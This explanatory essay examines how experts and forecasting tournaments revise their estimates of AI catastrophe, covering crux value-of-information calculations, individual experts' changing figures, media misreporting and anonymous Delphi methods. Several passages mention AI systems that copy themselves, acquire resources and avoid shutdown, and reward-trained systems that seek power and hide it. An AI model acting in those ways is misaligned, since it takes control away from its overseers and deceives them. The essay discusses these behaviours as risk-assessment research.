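Differences over the longer term explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to need people for a long time and robots to lag behind software, and they thought society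 might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

The last explanation is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. Both distrusted predictions that depend on a long chain of events, but they applied that distrust to opposite outcomes. Sceptics listed the steps that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the steps that would have to go right for it to survive. If four independent steps each have a 50% chance, the chance that all four happen is about 6%, which would be the probability of extinction for the sceptics' list and of survival for the concerned participants' list. Sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments that nobody had yet confirmed with real systems. This explanation has the weakest evidence, mainly the researchers' interpretation of what participants wrote.

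The four hypotheses don't include the possibility that people were protecting positions they had taken in public. Rosenberg and colleagues mention social incentives as a possible influence, but they don't compare participants who had published an estimate with those who hadn't.

### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question that will be settled soon and whose answer would change someone's long-range estimate. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on the most promising 33, and about an hour each on four. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and what their probability of catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated what that probability must be if the event didn't happen.

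Take someone whose overall estimate is 10%, and who sees a 20% chance of an event that would raise it to 30%. The average of their possible later estimates has to equal their present one, so if the event doesn't happen, their estimate must fall to

(0.10 − 0.20 × 0.30) / 0.80 = 0.05

or 5%. A person who says that some alarming development would triple their p(doom) should therefore also be ready to lower it if the deadline passes quietly.

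Rosenberg and colleagues score each crux by its value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event in the crux, their published figures match this formula:

H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

value = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U given C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))]

H measures uncertainty, using base-10 logarithms. It is zero when a person is certain and greatest when they put the probability at 50%. In the example, uncertainty is 0.141 before the answer and will average 0.122 afterwards, so the crux is worth 0.019. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.141, so this crux is worth about 14% of the maximum.

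That percentage compares the groups more fairly, because a sceptic at 0.1% has little uncertainty left to lose. Using each participant's best question, Rosenberg and colleagues found a median score of 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

A dramatic event can be a poor crux if people think it is very unlikely. If AI caused two deadly or very costly disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But sceptics put the chance of this at about 0.25%, so they would learn very little if it didn't happen. Other events score zero because they wouldn't change the estimate at all. In the project's published data, Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave an estimate of 3% whether or not AI played a part in the most expensive cyberattacks. Six questions scored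 zero for the median person in both groups, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release.

### The best questions for each side

These were among the most valuable questions due to be resolved by 2030. The figures are medians calculated separately, so they don't describe any one person and won't fit the formula exactly.

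| Group | Event | Chance of event | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | At least three of five named alignment researchers say their probability has halved | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.4% |
| Concerned | Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.0% |
| Concerned | Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% | 24% | 1.5% |
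| Sceptics | The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| Sceptics | Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said that a change of mind among those researchers wouldn't affect their estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants simply wanted to agree with their peers. They think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. Deutsch and Gerard called the first kind of influence normative and the second informational.

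The concerned group's best crux depends on what Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah say about their own p(doom). If publicity makes such people slow to announce a lower number, their silence can mislead others too. If three of them privately halved their estimates by 2030 but said nothing, concerned participants would see no change. By their own answers, those participants should then become more worried, when they should in fact become much less worried. The question also assumes that all five have a number they are willing to share, and Nanda has declined to give an interviewer his.

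The question most likely to bring the two groups together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, a version of this question would be expected to reduce disagreement more than any other question due to be resolved by 2030.

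The reduction would still be small, and most of it is expected to come from concerned people growing less worried as years pass without the danger appearing. A sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk at 0.20%, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Blake would rise to only 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they would disagree more. If it didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. The second outcome is more likely, so their gap of 22.7 percentage points should narrow by about one point on average.

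The answers to other questions would probably push people further apart. For example, ten participants thought catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, while eight thought it would be less likely, since such growth might show that people could control very powerful AI. If the two groups moved in opposite directions after such growth, both could be following Bayes' rule, even though an observer might accuse one of them of stubbornness or bias.

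### Promised and actual revisions

An observer can use these answers to measure under-updating on AI risk. The median sceptic said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. If METR reports those abilities in 2028 and a sceptic who gave those answers moves only to 0.3%, they will have made just under half of the change they predicted, measured in log odds.

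Most of the questions run until 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published new estimates from the same participants. One question that could be answered sooner was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems then unsolved. The sceptics' median estimate was 20%, and the concerned group's was only 10%.

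By the participants' own answers, such a solution should change their forecasts very little. The concerned group's median p(doom) was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' corresponding medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. A participant who gave the same p(doom) before and after such a proof could therefore be updating correctly.

The project gives an early sign that people don't always update as they said they would. Concerned participants often predicted that particular AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates when politicians and the public merely began to pay attention. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent. Although it might be defensible, since a broad change in attitudes makes many policies more likely and a single law may be little guide to what comes next, a fall from 60% to 30% is hard to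 reconcile with a belief that policy hardly matters.

Participants' predictions of how they would update were also unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two AI disasters, their median estimate of existential catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate of the risk. Someone who gave both answers could later cite one of them to justify either raising or lowering their estimate.

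Vague wording leaves similar room for excuses. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether a model would count as avoiding shutdown if it rented servers from several companies and restarted itself when one copy went down, or whether it would have to break into secure computing centres. One sceptic pointed out that METR might find the abilities only in a very weak form. If that happened, the sceptic could reasonably update less than promised, because the promised update was an average over every result that might count as a yes.

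### Agreement over centuries

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues returned to the subject in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The paper covers two studies and concludes that neither group changed its long-term estimates, although both had registered cruxes due to resolve by 2030. It also reports that the groups' estimates for horizons of centuries converged at 30% to 40%.

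The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, which seems to conflict with the first conclusion. But the fall is small, equivalent to the update from seeing evidence three quarters as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and half of the people whose changes produced it credited outside events. The 2024 report summarized the same figures by saying that neither group "substantially updated toward the other's views". That is a fair summary of how much the groups persuaded each other, but it leaves out changes by individuals, one of whom halved their estimate.

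The figures of 30% and 40% come from a survey about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Besides extinction, it counted AI halving the human population or reducing average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The medians for at least one of these outcomes were as follows:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
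| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40%, but medians of separate answers don't have to sum to the median of the total.

Much of the apparent gap between the groups therefore depends on the question asked. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high, and over a thousand years the two medians were close. The sceptics' median was higher than the concerned group's, at 4% compared with 2%, for a large drop in well-being by 2100 caused by people misusing AI.

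The two groups gave closer answers about the longer period, but this was a separate question and nobody had changed their mind. Similar totals also do not mean that the groups expect the same future, since the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100 and the sceptics put most of theirs after it. Nobody can check a forecast for 3023, and some participants may have chosen a figure near a third because they had little idea what would happen.

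A sceptic known for a p(doom) of 0.1% might also believe that AI has a 30% chance of eventually doing terrible harm to humanity, but keep repeating 0.1% in interviews for fear of seeming to have changed sides.

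## How the numbers of well-known AI experts have moved

Many well-known people have given a p(doom), but few have publicly answered the same question twice. Journalists often quote Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. They also quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, whose companies develop AI, along with Yudkowsky, Christiano and Carlsmith. Of these eight, only Carlsmith has clearly revised an estimate with a fixed definition and deadline. Hinton, Amodei and Christiano have given figures at different dates that can be roughly compared.

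This section also includes two less famous writers. Liam Robins, a mathematics student, published his p(doom) in 2025 and again in 2026, with a long explanation each time. *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, a forum post, reports that its writer became less worried.

| Person | Earlier figure | Later figure | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | April 2021: "~5%" by 2070 | May 2022: ">10%" by 2070 | Yes |
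| Hinton | 10% | December 2024: 10 to 20% within 30 years | Roughly |
| Amodei | 2023: 10 to 25% | 2025: 25% | Roughly |
| Christiano | 2023: 22%, with no deadline | September 2026: 15% within three years | No |
| Robins | June 2025: 2.76% | August 2026: 17.42% | Roughly, but with a new method |
| Forum author | 5%, recalled from a couple of years before | About 1% | Unclear |

### Carlsmith's revised report

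Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the argument for concern into six claims: (1) by 2070, it will be possible to build AI systems that plan and understand how to gain power; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe versions will be much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive; (4) some of the unsafe ones will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about a 5% chance that all six are true.

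In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying that his estimate was now above 10%. The two figures are comparable because the question had not changed. His odds of catastrophe rose from 1:19 (5%) to at least 1:9 (10%), which is the right response to evidence that is a little more than twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

Publishing the 5% figure didn't stop him from changing it, but he had made the change easy for himself. In the report, he calls the figure "highly-unstable" and says he mainly hopes to set out the arguments, not to promote a number. Salamon and Rayhawk would call this a social line of retreat.

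Carlsmith may still have changed his private estimate before his public one. In a note dated 13 months after the report's release, he wrote that he had realised "fairly quickly" after releasing it that the number was too low. He doesn't say exactly when he changed his mind, so the delay could have been short. He may also have waited for an innocent reason, such as wanting to settle on a better number first.

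In his 2023 essay on predictable updating, Carlsmith explains the change largely as his feelings catching up with what he already believed. When he first heard about AI risk, in 2013, he laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. He came to accept the arguments, but the danger still didn't feel real, and he took that as a reason for doubt. He later decided that his gut was a poor judge of AI. In April 2023, for example, he read a paper about 25 AI characters living in a simulated town and felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself, even though he had fully expected someone to build such a thing and a friend had predicted it months earlier.

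### Hinton and Amodei

In December 2024, Hinton was asked on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme whether he had changed his earlier estimate of a one in ten chance of an AI apocalypse. He replied, "Not really, 10 to 20 per cent." Another guest remarked that his estimate was going up. The new figure looks like an increase, but Hinton evidently thought he was giving much the same answer less precisely.

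That answer also took other people's opinions into account. In a question-and-answer session earlier in 2024, he had said that he personally thought the risk was above 50%. He gave 10 to 20% in public because other people thought the risk was lower. This is a reasonable way to form an estimate, and he was open about it, but most people who quote the 10 to 20% don't mention the adjustment.

Amodei said in a 2023 podcast interview that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. In 2025, according to Axios, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He might have become more worried, or he might have given the top of an unchanged range because an interviewer wanted a single number. The wording also changed, and things could go really badly without threatening civilisation.

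Bengio's change of mind is better known than any of these, but it can't be measured because he doesn't appear to have published a probability of catastrophe beforehand. He has said that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, persuaded him that human-level AI could arrive much sooner than he had thought, and he soon began to warn of catastrophe. Having no number to defend might have made it easier for him to change his mind, but his career in AI research gave him reason to hope the worriers were wrong.

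LeCun, Yudkowsky and Musk are missing from the table for different reasons. LeCun describes the risk as effectively zero, which could hide a large change, since someone might use the same words for one in a million and one in a thousand. Yudkowsky rejects the question as people usually ask it. News reports attribute similar figures to Musk at different times, but the reports may all go back to one statement.

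### Christiano's shorter deadlines

In 2023 Christiano publicly estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He also estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the development of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future in some way by then.

Christiano warned readers not to take his numbers too literally. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. In log odds, the drop from 66% to 33% is almost twice the size of Carlsmith's revision over 13 months.

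Christiano gave his newest figures in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of AI progress accelerating so fast that humans would irreversibly lose control "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

Christiano gave two main reasons. First, AI might soon take over AI research, after which each improvement would speed up the next. He thought this could take from several months to several years. Second, companies train AI systems to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead the systems to seek power and hide what they were doing. Researchers had long considered this possible in theory, and he thought recent incidents suggested it could happen in practice.

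The 15% is lower than the 22% he gave in 2023, but it covers only three years, and the earlier figure had no deadline. If his total were still 22%, about two thirds of it would fall before September 2029. He may instead have raised the total, or he may mean something slightly different by losing control than by a takeover. His use of the word "now" suggests that he has become more worried about the near future, but we can't tell from the figures by how much.

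The new figures will be more useful later, because his next estimate can be calculated from them. He gives the first year a 96% chance of passing safely, and the second and third years account for the remaining 11 percentage points of the 15% risk. If nothing happens by September 2027, his probability for the next two years should be 11 divided by 96, or about 11.5%, unless he has learned something else. But if he tells an interviewer in 2027 that the risk is still "15% over the next three years", he will have made a new forecast, ending in 2030, and many readers would think he hadn't changed his estimate because the wording is the same.

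### A student who shows his working

*My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) gives a p(doom) to two decimal places, which most experts would avoid doing. Robins assigned a probability to each of several reasons why AI might not doom humanity by 2040, including AGI arriving late, AI systems turning out to be moral, and developers stopping a dangerous system in time. Combining these probabilities gave 30.63%.

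He then multiplied this figure by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials didn't seem worried either. The result was 2.76%. Robins called the multipliers Bayes factors (likelihood ratios), but these should multiply the odds, not the probability. Multiplying the odds would have given about 3.8%.

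Within 14 months he had changed his figure three times:

| When | Before the reductions | Final p(doom) | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 30.6% | 2.76% | First estimate |
| 23 June 2025 | 37.5% | 3.38% | Anthropic's tests found harmful behaviour in AI models |
| Soon afterwards, in a debate | About 38% | 8% | Smaller reductions for other people's views |
| 6 August 2026 | 42.2% | 17.42% | A different way of allowing for other people's views |

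The debate was on a podcast whose host, Liron Shapira, wants to persuade the public that AI could soon cause human extinction. Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* includes a recording and transcript. Under questioning, Robins raised his three multipliers to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which brought his p(doom) from about 3% to about 8%. Shapira exaggerated when he said this was equivalent to going from 50% to more than 90%. The same change in odds would take someone from 50% to about 74%, but Robins's revision was still large for a single conversation.

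The revision to 8% may not have lasted. Near the end of the debate, Robins said that his gut feeling was still about 5%. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) takes unusual care to explain his revisions, but he compares his new estimate with 3.38% and never mentions the 8%. He also describes the weight he gave superforecasters in 2025 as 80%, which matches his multiplier before the debate rather than the one he adopted during it. Perhaps he forgot, or perhaps he returned to his earlier view after leaving the studio, as in Tetlock's elastic-band shifts.

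Robins says new evidence about AI itself caused only a small part of the rise to 17.42%. His estimate before allowing for other people's views rose from 37.5% to 42.2%. If he had applied his original multipliers to the new figure, his p(doom) would have been 3.8%. But he had also become more hopeful that people would stop a dangerous AI system in time, because several alarming but limited incidents had made companies and officials pay attention.

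Most of the rise came from dropping two of the reductions and weakening the third. He decided that failed religious prophecies were a poor guide to warnings by leading scientists about their own field. He had also treated the silence of AI developers and officials as a sign that they saw little danger, and in 2026 many developers said publicly that they did see danger. He still gave superforecasters a weight of 60%, but trusted them less because they had so badly underestimated AI's chances at the Mathematical Olympiad. Their median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, so his new figure was

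0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

With the old weight of 80%, the average would have been about 9%. Robins admits that the choice of 60% is largely arbitrary. The average also mixes different questions, because the superforecasters estimated the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity.

Adjustments like these make it easy to keep an estimate where its author expects it to be. Before writing his first post, Robins thought the risk was between 1% and 5%, and he warned readers to be suspicious when a long analysis confirms what its author already believed. One reader suggested that Robins might have chosen different multipliers if the first part of his calculation had come out differently.

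Allowances for other people's views also make a change of opinion less visible. Robins gives his own analysis a weight of 40%, so when it rises by 10 percentage points, his p(doom) will rise by only 4. Hinton's public figure should behave similarly, because he also allows for other people's views. Neither would be under-updating if he gives those views the right weight, but an observer who took the published figures as purely their own judgment could easily think they were.

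Robins multiplied his odds by about six between June 2025 and August 2026, even though each post had his p(doom) in its title. *My AI Vibes are Shifting* lowered its estimate from 5% to 1%, which divides the odds by about five. The post took half an hour to write, calls its figures "vibes" and warns that they might be badly wrong. Neither writer seems to have found it hard to abandon a public number. But neither is a famous researcher, and a student who has little reputation to protect and whose audience praises him for changing his mind is not a good guide to how Hinton or Amodei would behave.

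### Errors in the retelling

Experts' statements are already hard to compare, and news reports add errors. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade", then restates it as more than 10% by 2030. The error may have come from Coxon's statement, in a resignation thread, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If the risk were the same every year, 10% in a decade would mean about 4% by the end of 2030, so the restatement more than doubles the estimated risk by that date.

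Dates can be wrong too. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) is dated 22 October and says that Hubinger made his statement "a couple of weeks ago". Hubinger made it in early September, and Harford probably wrote the column later that month. An error of a few weeks matters if a major AI model came out in between, because an expert's statement might then seem to take account of a model that hadn't been released yet.

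News articles also repeat old numbers as though they were new. The Axios article from September 2026 gives Hinton's 10 to 20% and Musk's "as high as 20%" without dates. TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* also attributes 10 to 20% to Musk. Someone collecting these figures might mistake one remark reported twice for evidence that Musk's estimate had held steady for years.

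Rounding causes the most trouble near 0% and 100%. TweakTown's headline figure for Yampolskiy's estimate is 99.999999%, while *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives it as 99%. The first means odds of almost 100 million to 1, and the second means 99 to 1. Moving from 99% to 99.999999% would take evidence about a million times as likely if doom is coming as if it is not. It is much more likely that Yampolskiy meant "almost certain" both times.

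A change in the outcome being discussed can be harder to notice than a change in the number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) includes Christiano among those pioneers. Christiano did write that most people could die if humanity lost control of a superintelligence, but his 4% and 15% were estimates of losing control, not of extinction.

### Reasons to hold a line

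Some experts have strong reasons not to change their public figures. Simon Fraser University's chart of published estimates flags a conflict of interest for people who lead or co-founded companies building advanced AI, with a note that the flag is not an accusation of dishonesty.

It is less obvious which way that conflict pushes them. Axios reports that, a few weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster or deliberate fear marketing. A high p(doom) can make a company's product sound powerful, but it also gives people reason to ask why the company is building it. Once an executive has found a figure that investors, staff and regulators will tolerate, any change is risky, because a lower number may look like an attempt to reassure investors and a higher one may look like an admission.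 The executive could avoid both risks by repeating the old figure.

In a thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was in a position to know. But he had also just resigned in protest, and he gave no private numbers in that post. Someone who honestly puts the risk at 10% in public could still be frightened by it.

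If Coxon is right, softened statements can mislead other forecasters as well as the public. In 2025 Robins cut his p(doom) by 40% because AI developers and officials seemed calm. He later called this politically naive.

Carlsmith described these pressures in November 2025, when he announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy to work at Anthropic on the intended character of its Claude models. He had agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He still expected informal pressure, and noted that outsiders treat an employee's opinions differently, which can discourage an employee from speaking at all. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and could afford a fall in the value of Anthropic's shares.

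He worried that the job might change his beliefs as well as what he said about them. He was glad he had published many of his main views before joining, although he didn't want to promise never to move closer to his new colleagues' opinions. Those publications should make any drift towards the company's views easier to notice.

Christiano's new role puts him in a similar position. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the board of the company the foundation controls. Readers disagreed about how the role had affected his statement. One thought he had softened his tone because he had become a director, and advised others to allow for that. Another found the post starker than his earlier writing, and suggested that the danger had grown enough to outweigh any softening. Both could be right, in which case his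 public statements would understate how much his views had changed.

Readers also asked Christiano about an agreement he had signed when he left OpenAI in 2021, which restricted criticism of the company. He confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement and hadn't discussed it publicly before, but he disputed one reader's account of what it meant. He said he had no OpenAI shares. Agreements like this could keep former employees' public statements milder than their opinions for years, even if they had no wish to appear consistent.

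Campaigners have the opposite problem, because someone who raises money or sells books by warning that AI will probably kill everyone would disappoint many supporters by announcing a p(doom) of 20%. Shapira calls estimates between 10% and 90% the "sane zone", and included Robins's 8% as a favour. An audience like his rewards people for changing their minds, but it may reward them more for raising their estimates than for lowering them.

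Shapira also said that Robins was probably the first guest in the podcast's first year to make a significant revision during a conversation. The rarity of such revisions fits Tetlock's finding that people mostly defend a position after they have taken it. But experts who answered anonymously at the Harvard event hardly changed their answers in an evening either, so this rarity doesn't prove that the podcast's audience prevented revisions.

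### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared the same experts' public and private estimates of AI catastrophe. Surveys such as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* collect experts' views without checking them against what the same people have said in public. The Loss-of-Confidence Project found that most scientists who had lost faith in one of their own findings had not said so publicly. AI experts could likewise have changed their p(doom) without saying so.

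Researchers could start with experts who have already given a public probability on a known date. They would ask each expert a question with the same definition and deadline as the original statement, replacing phrases such as "the next decade" with a calendar date. Half the experts, chosen at random, would give a new answer for publication under their own names, and the other half would answer in confidence. Asking each expert for both answers would be simpler, but many would probably give the same answer twice to avoid a visible discrepancy, as economists seem to do in anonymous surveys. If the confidential answers had moved further from the old public estimates than the published answers had, that would be good evidence that public estimates lag behind private beliefs.

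The study would need a fair number of people because individual answers are so noisy. Suppose the change in each expert's log odds typically varies by 0.7, about the distance between 50% and 66%. The researchers would then need roughly 50 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.4, such as that between 10% and 14%. That is more than the number of AI experts who completed the 2022 tournament, but far fewer than the 339 people on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel.

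A promise of confidentiality might not be enough for well-known experts who fear a leak. Survey researchers have a technique called randomised response for embarrassing questions. Each expert would privately roll a die before answering whether their current probability was higher than their last public one. Someone who rolled a 1 would say yes regardless of the truth, someone who rolled a 6 would say no, and everyone else would answer honestly. Nobody could then tell what a particular yes meant, but the researchers could still work out the true share for the group:

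true share = (share answering yes − 1/6) ÷ 2/3

If 60% said yes, the true share would be about 65%. Because of the extra noise, the study would need more than twice as many people, and it would measure only the direction of each group's changes, not their size.

The researchers would also have to ask everyone again later, because a gap between public and private figures doesn't show that experts update slowly. If an expert always announces half of what they believe, a private rise from 10% to 30% will appear in public as a rise from 5% to 15%. Both public figures are too low, but they still show the rise. An expert who states their private figure but never goes above 10% in public would say 10% both times.

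*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports two surveys taken about an hour apart. Of the 129 people who answered the first, 40 had no matching answers in the second, and a study lasting a year would lose many more. The surveys also asked people how confident they were in their estimates. Between the surveys, about 35% became more confident and only 8% less, and average confidence rose even among people whose estimates stayed the same. An expert's p(doom) can therefore stay at 10% while becoming harder to change, so researchers should ask about confidence as well as probability.

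The experts whose private estimates differ most from their public ones might refuse to take part in the study. A chief executive who says 10% in public but believes 40% would gain nothing by telling researchers, so the study would probably underestimate the gap for the people whose numbers the public hears most often.

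## Practices meant to keep catastrophe estimates open to revision

Experts who worry about getting stuck on a number can give estimates anonymously, have them scored for accuracy, bet on them, keep a dated record of their revisions, or replace the single number with a measure that shows how little evidence the estimate rests on. Each practice makes it easier to change an estimate or harder to leave it alone. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of them makes AI experts revise a p(doom) faster, so the evidence comes mostly from other fields.

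### Anonymous rounds

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get forecasts from experts without putting them in a room together. A facilitator sends a question to a panel, and each member answers privately. The facilitator then sends back a summary of the answers, such as the median, often with the reasons people gave, and everyone answers again. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, and the final median usually becomes the group's forecast.

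Because the panel's answers are anonymous, a member can move from 5% to 20% without looking inconsistent, which should weaken the reputation motive. The consistency motive remains because everyone still records a first answer, and Falk and Zimmermann's later work suggests that recording one may be enough to slow updating.

In RAND's early experiments, face-to-face discussion made group estimates less accurate more often than not, while anonymous feedback usually made them more accurate. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of independent estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Delphi groups were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two.

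A panel's median forecast improves only if people who start far from the truth move more than people who start close to it. If everyone moves towards the median at the same speed, the answers bunch together but the median stays the same. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that the panellists who were most accurate at first changed their forecasts least. They also found that people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but that their changes were more likely to be improvements. A panel whose forecasts hardly change may therefore be updating better than one that converges quickly.

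Later results are mixed. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites a 2005 experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which feedback improved accuracy, whether it consisted of statistics or arguments. It also cites a 2011 study by Lorenz and colleagues in which groups given statistical feedback were no more accurate than groups given none.

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, tested how readily people change their answers in private. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about coming events. After each answer, participants read six to 18 other people's answers, with reasons, and could then revise their own. The researchers chose these answers so that two thirds always disagreed with the participant. Participants switched at most slightly more than one answer in ten, and the switches made them no more accurate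 overall.

The lack of improvement is weak evidence against Delphi, because the experiment showed participants a majority that disagreed with them whether they were right or wrong. On eight of the ten questions, most participants had started with the correct answer, so many of them were right to ignore that majority. Yes-or-no answers also hide smaller changes, such as a fall in confidence from 80% to 55%. Bolger and colleagues note that real Delphi panels tend to change their answers much more. Still, their participants kept about nine in ten answers despite having no reputation at stake, which is further evidence that anonymity alone doesn't make people flexible. Participants who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but those who had been less confident did not.

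Panellists often change their answers for reasons other than hearing other people's opinions. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* analyses 2,298 reasons that participants in three surveys gave for changing a score. The most common, mentioned 482 times, was having had time to reflect. Another 424 involved thinking about the question from someone else's point of view, and participants attributed 291 of these to having seen other participants' scores. Much of Delphi's effect may therefore come from answering the same question again a few weeks later, which an AI expert could do without a panel. Some of these changes will be noise, though, like the daily swings Christiano described in his own estimates.

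Delphi has also been used on AI risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from September to November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The experts rated whichever of 24 kinds of risk they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Before the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and read anonymous comments.

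On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if governments and companies took no new precautions, and at 12% if they took "pragmatic" ones. These figures are not comparable with most p(doom) estimates, because "catastrophic" included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

Saeri and colleagues concentrate on the panel's final answers, not on how much its members changed their answers between rounds. They have published their data, so other researchers could study those changes. To save time, the questionnaire came filled in with each expert's previous answers in the later rounds, and any such study would have to allow for this. An expert in a hurry could leave the answers as they were, and the data would look the same as if the expert had carefully reconsidered and kept them. A better test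 of updating would use a blank form and show experts their old answers only after they had given new ones.

The experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues call such disputes "disagreements the Delphi method exposes rather than resolves". This may be the right outcome, since panel members who agreed on 12% only because they could see one another's answers would have learned nothing about AI.

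Anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to agree. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, conclude from research in social psychology that panellists may treat another member's confidence as a sign of status, even when it is a poor guide to knowledge, and that an apparent consensus can strongly influence the final answers. The method also takes a lot of work. The OTexts textbook chapter *The Delphi method* says that success depends heavily on the facilitator, who must pass on all the important information because the experts never meet.

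Not knowing which expert gave which answer also puts the public at a disadvantage. Many of the experts in the 2025 study are named as coauthors, but readers can't check whether someone who works for an AI company gave lower figures than an academic did, or ask the person who said 60% to explain why.

### Paying people to predict each other

Scoring forecasts worked well in Tetlock's tournaments, but it can't work directly for human extinction, because nobody would be left to be scored or rewarded.

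Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reciprocal Scoring* that organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. If the other group's median for extinction by 2100 is 2%, someone who said 3% earns more than someone who said 10%. The organisers can pay out as soon as everyone has answered, instead of waiting for the outcome.

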